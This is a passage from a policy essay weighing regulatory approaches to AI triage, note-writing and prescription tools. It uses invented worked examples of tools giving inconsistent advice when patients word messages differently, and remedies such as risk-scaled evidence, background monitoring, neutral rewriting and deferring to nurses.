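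In December 2025, the American Hospital Association responded to an earlier FDA request by urging the agency to focus monitoring on higher-risk AI devices, according to 24x7. It was also concerned that rural and safety-net hospitals lack resources. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes bias as a problem that existing device rules don't fully cover.

The case for scaling the required evidence to the risk is that reviewers, money and clinicians' time are limited. If a note-writing tool drops a symptom, the doctor who heard it can add it back, but if a chatbot tells a man with a possible clot to rest at home, there may be nobody to correct it. Requiring the same evidence for both would waste effort on the note-writing tool that could have gone into checking the chatbot.

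A rough estimate of the harm is

$$\text{serious harms}=N\times h\times(1-c)\times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of high-stakes uses, $h$ is the harmful flip rate, $c$ is the share of flips that a clinician catches and $s$ is the share of the rest that cause serious harm. The following numbers are invented:

| Tool | $N$ | $h$ | $c$ | $s$ | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing triage | 10,000 | 2% | 0% | 5% | 10 |
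| Note-writer | 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 10 |

The note-writer is far safer per use but does as much total harm because many more doctors use it. The FDA's risk grid doesn't account for the number of patients, but a risk-based rule should.

The Chamber also wants tests to identify where a system "performs reliably, where it does not", and what safeguards it needs, which is roughly what a good consistency test does. It asked the FDA to count both over-triage and under-triage as harmful and to publish worked examples of how it would rate different devices. It opposed treating every patient-facing tool as high-risk. In its view, a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future visit is much less risky than one that recommends changing a dose now.

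One weakness of this approach is that a company could lower its tool's official risk by adding a human reviewer, without making patients much safer. The Chamber would take into account any reviewer between the output and the patient, which makes sense for most errors, but reviewers who see one message at a time seldom notice inconsistency.

The company can solve this by measuring $c$ instead of assuming it. It could mix the 12 harmful flips into a set of ordinary cases, give them to nurses who don't know which are which, and count how many they correct. If the nurses corrected nine, three unsafe recommendations in 600 cases, or 0.5%, would remain. But the upper limit would still be about 1.3%, so the company would need a larger test to show that the tool and the nurses together met the 1% limit.

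The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries between risk categories, because "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". Evidence requirements can increase gradually, but a decision to block a product needs a threshold. Intermediate restrictions would at least reduce the difference in treatment between tools just above and just below that threshold.

### Release now and monitor

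Innolitics supports the FDA's idea of accepting less proof before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. It argues that "trading premarket burden for postmarket rigor is better for industry and FDA alike". A small company could spread its testing costs over the product's life, and the FDA would learn how the tool performs with real patients in many hospitals.

This argument is stronger for releasing an untested tool than for releasing one that has failed. Before the test, the company did not know how often harmful flips happened. Now it knows they happen in about 2% of cases, and monitoring would mostly confirm this while patients were harmed. But if the FDA were lenient toward untested tools and strict toward those that failed, companies would have a reason not to test. The agency should therefore require every company to run the test, even if it lets some tools that fail be sold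 with conditions.

Ordinary monitoring is also poor at detecting flips, because each patient sends only one version of a message. In the triage example above, 200 harmful flips a year would cause about ten serious harms. A hospital would see fewer than one of these a month, among many serious harms with other causes, and nothing in the record would connect those caused by flips to the patients' tone or spelling.

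The monitor can solve this by running perturbations itself. After the tool answers each urgent message, the monitor could reword the message and send the copy through the tool in the background. Innolitics proposed a similar nightly test, in which an AI would generate cases suited to each hospital. The FDA now asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

A hospital system with 10,000 urgent messages a year receives about 770 in four weeks. If the system reworded each message once, a tool with a 2% harmful flip rate would produce about 15 harmful flips, and one with a 0.5% rate about four. A rule that suspended the tool after nine harmful flips would stop the worse tool 97% of the time and the better one about 2%. But during those four weeks, up to 15 urgent patients might have waited too long because of how they worded their messages. A premarket test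 could have found the same fault without involving any of them.

Companies would also have to agree to the monitoring. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the groups considered existing quality management rules sufficient.

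*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, had already argued that the FDA's powers before and after sale were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has asked for flexible guidance without "burdensome regulatory mandates", but also notes that few established protocols set out who should monitor these tools and how.

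If the FDA relaxed its premarket demands and then failed to secure real monitoring, patients would lose a protection and get no replacement. If the agency does accept monitoring in place of some premarket demands, it should write the background test and the suspension rule into the permission to sell. The six-monthly reports that the FDA suggests for its TEMPO pilot would be too slow for a tool that sorts urgent messages.

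### Comparison with the care patients get now

Blocking a tool can also harm patients. Suppose a clinic's messages sit in a shared inbox, and 30% of its urgent patients wait too long. With the tool, only 5% would, including 2% delayed because irrelevant information changed its advice. If the clinic received 10,000 urgent messages a year, blocking the tool would delay 2,500 more people than using it. Some people have no clinic to write to, and their only alternative to imperfect advice may be no advice at all.

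The Chamber makes part of this argument. It warns that a badly designed framework "risks delaying patient access to beneficial tools" and says that AI can expand care in underserved communities.

But the tool's maker would have to show that patients do better with it. Chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, and treatment failed about as often with AI as without it in the Kenyan trial. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot won't necessarily help patients just because they have little or no access to a doctor.

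An average improvement can also hide a loss for one group. Suppose that 7,000 of the clinic's urgent messages are calm and 3,000 are frantic:

| | Calm patients delayed | Frantic patients delayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inbox | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Tool | 140 | 1,050 | 1,190 |
| Tool for calm messages, inbox for frantic ones | 140 | 900 | 1,040 |

The tool reduces delays by 60% but makes frantic patients worse off than before, whereas an inbox is equally slow for everyone. Someone who favors this comparison could reply that the clinic should use the tool only where it helps, as in the last row. That is a good answer if the clinic can reliably identify the frantic messages, and having a nurse read them first would be even better.

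The current level of care is also partly a choice, because a health system that can afford the tool may be able to hire another nurse or buy a more consistent tool instead. If nothing better exists and a regulator therefore allows a tool that failed the test, the permission should expire after a year or so. To renew it, the maker should have to show that there is still nothing better.

### Narrowing what the tool does

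A maker can often keep a tool that fails the test out of its most dangerous uses without withdrawing it. If a message sorter's harmful inconsistencies occur mostly in messages about chest pain, the maker could limit it to prescription requests and appointment questions.

The tool must then recognize the messages it should not handle, and it may do that inconsistently too. A patient who asks for more heartburn tablets and mentions "abit of presure in my chest" halfway down could still end up in the automated queue. The maker therefore needs to test this filtering step with the same rewritten messages it uses to test the tool's advice. Writing "not for emergencies" in the instructions would achieve little, because patients don't always know when they are having an emergency.

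Developers could also narrow the tool by not letting the language model make the decision. UpDoc, the insulin app, uses conversation to collect information and a fixed protocol to calculate the dose. Similarly, a triage tool could have a model fill in a checklist with items such as whether one or both legs are swollen, when the swelling started and whether the patient has traveled. The tool would then apply a rule that doctors wrote. An anxious tone could change the advice only by changing an answer on the checklist, and a nurse could check those answers against the patient's message.

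The evidence for this comes mostly from UpDoc's design, since its public record includes no consistency results. The approach also loses any information the checklist doesn't cover. The strict early version of SmartGuideline failed to answer 8.5% of questions. If a triage tool refused to handle the same share of 100,000 messages a year, staff would have to sort 8,500 themselves, which would take 425 hours at three minutes each.

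Restricting a tool can also be unfair. A tool that fails on misspelled messages could pass them to staff. But if staff take two days to answer and the tool takes a minute, people with limited English will wait longest. A hospital should put the excluded messages at the front of the staff's queue.

### Rewriting messages in neutral language

Software could rewrite each message before the model reads it. The frightened version of the calf-pain message would become "58-year-old man. Left calf sore and swollen since Tuesday, two days after a ten-hour flight. Right leg fine. Asks whether he needs to be seen." Ideally, the calm and misspelled versions would become exactly the same text, so differences in tone and spelling could not affect the model's advice.

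At the five cents per answer assumed for the hospital audit, rewriting 100,000 messages a year would cost about $5,000. The greater concern is that rewriting could lose medical information. In the MedPerturb study, GPT-4's summaries, which may have left out symptoms, made medical students more likely to recommend managing at home. A rewriting step meant to prevent under-triage could cause it in the same way.

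Hedges are the hardest part. For the cancer patient who wrote "some difficulty swallowing", deleting "some" would probably have led GPT-4o to recommend the visit physicians wanted. But a patient who writes "some chest pain, maybe" may really be unsure, and deleting the doubt would overstate the evidence. In triage, overstating a symptom is usually safer than understating it.

Correcting spelling is less risky than removing emotion, but it still needs limits. A program might change a misspelled "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure, to "hydroxyzine", which treats itching and anxiety. The software should leave uncertain drug names alone and ask the patient. The clinician should always be able to see the original message, since fear can be a symptom.

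There is little direct evidence that neutral rewriting makes triage safer. A maker that wants to rely on it should repeat the consistency test with the rewriting step switched on and check that the tool still responds when a symptom changes.

### Asking several versions and deferring to a clinician

The tool can also answer the original message and a neutral version, and pass the case to a clinician if the answers differ. The two versions have to differ in the detail that causes the problem. Sending the same frantic message three times only reduces run-to-run variation, which is probably why majority votes didn't protect the models in *Sense and Sensitivity*.

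The table shows how this might work for 100,000 messages, of which 10,000 are urgent. It assumes that the answers differ for 400 urgent messages and 3,600 others, and that nurses sort all 4,000 correctly.

| Policy | Urgent messages under-triaged | Other messages over-triaged | Nurses' review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the original message only | 500 | 4,500 | None |
| Ask twice, and let a nurse decide if the answers differ | 200 | 2,700 | 200 hours |
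| Ask twice, and use the more urgent answer | 200 | 6,300 | None |

Deferring to a nurse prevents 300 delays and 1,800 unnecessary same-day calls. At ten minutes each, those calls would take more time than the reviews. If the nurses under-triaged a tenth of the urgent messages they reviewed, 240 patients would wait too long instead of 200, which is still less than half the original number. The extra model answers and the rewriting would cost about $10,000.

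For the remaining 200 patients, the tool gave unsafe advice on both versions. Comparing the two answers can't reveal those errors, so this remedy doesn't replace a limit on under-triage.

The closest evidence comes from a trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which a warning light improved physicians' scores. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the trial didn't test reactions to patients' wording. Warnings also work only if people act on them, and the Kenyan clinicians often did not. It would be safer to withhold the tool's recommendation when its answers differ, so that the nurse has to read the message without it.

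A chatbot that patients use at night may have no clinician to defer to. When its answers conflict, it could give the more urgent one, but this would cause more unnecessary visits. In the table, that policy over-triages 1,800 more patients than using the original message alone. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a possible clot or heart attack, but emergency departments would get noticeably more visits if millions of people used such a chatbot.

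### Four tools after the same failed test

Suppose four different tools each made 12 harmful flips in 600 cases. A note-writing tool left out an important symptom when the patient sounded upset. A triage tool for clinicians suggested too slow a queue, and a triage chatbot for patients told people to stay home when they needed care. The fourth tool renews prescriptions without a clinician's approval. When a patient on blood thinners reported black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, it referred the patient to a doctor, but it renewed the drug when the same message contained typing errors.

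The note-writer should stay available if doctors check each note soon after the visit and know that the tool tends to leave out symptoms when patients are upset. Unlike a nurse reading one message, the doctor heard what the patient said and can compare it with the draft. The maker should still have to fix the fault, because a tool used in millions of visits can do a lot of harm even if doctors catch most errors.

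The triage tool for clinicians should not sort urgent messages with a nurse's approval as the only safeguard. It would be better to run two versions of each message through the tool and, when the answers differ, have a nurse decide without seeing its suggestion. If a repeat test showed that this brought harmful flips below the limit, the hospital could use the tool for urgent messages.

The patient chatbot should not be offered for urgent symptoms until it passes the test, because nobody checks its advice before it reaches the patient. The claim that it is better than nothing needs to be tested in a trial. The maker could still offer it for lower-risk tasks, such as preparing questions for an appointment, if it reliably tells patients with urgent symptoms to seek care.

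The prescription tool should no longer renew prescriptions on its own, but it could still prepare renewals for a doctor or pharmacist to approve, provided that they read the patient's own message and not just the tool's summary. Refusing every doubtful request would be dangerous too, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner could have a stroke. The FDA may not be the only authority involved. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

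Supporters of the four approaches would treat these tools differently. The entries below are inferences from their arguments, since the groups have not published decisions on these examples.

| Tool | Proof before use | More proof for riskier tools | Release and monitor | Compare with current care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writer | Block until it passes | Allow with a warning and a doctor's check | Allow, and compare samples of notes with recordings | Allow if notes are at least as complete as doctors' own |
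| Triage for clinicians | Block until it passes | Restrict to non-urgent messages, or defer when answers differ | Allow with background rewrites and a suspension rule | Allow where urgent messages now wait longer, if no group does worse |
| Triage for patients | Block until it passes | Block for urgent symptoms and allow low-risk uses | Allow a small, closely watched release | Allow only if a trial shows that users get better care than they do now |
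| Autonomous prescription renewal | Block until it passes | Require a clinician's approval, especially for dangerous drugs | Run it in the background while clinicians decide | Allow a short emergency supply if the patient would otherwise run out |
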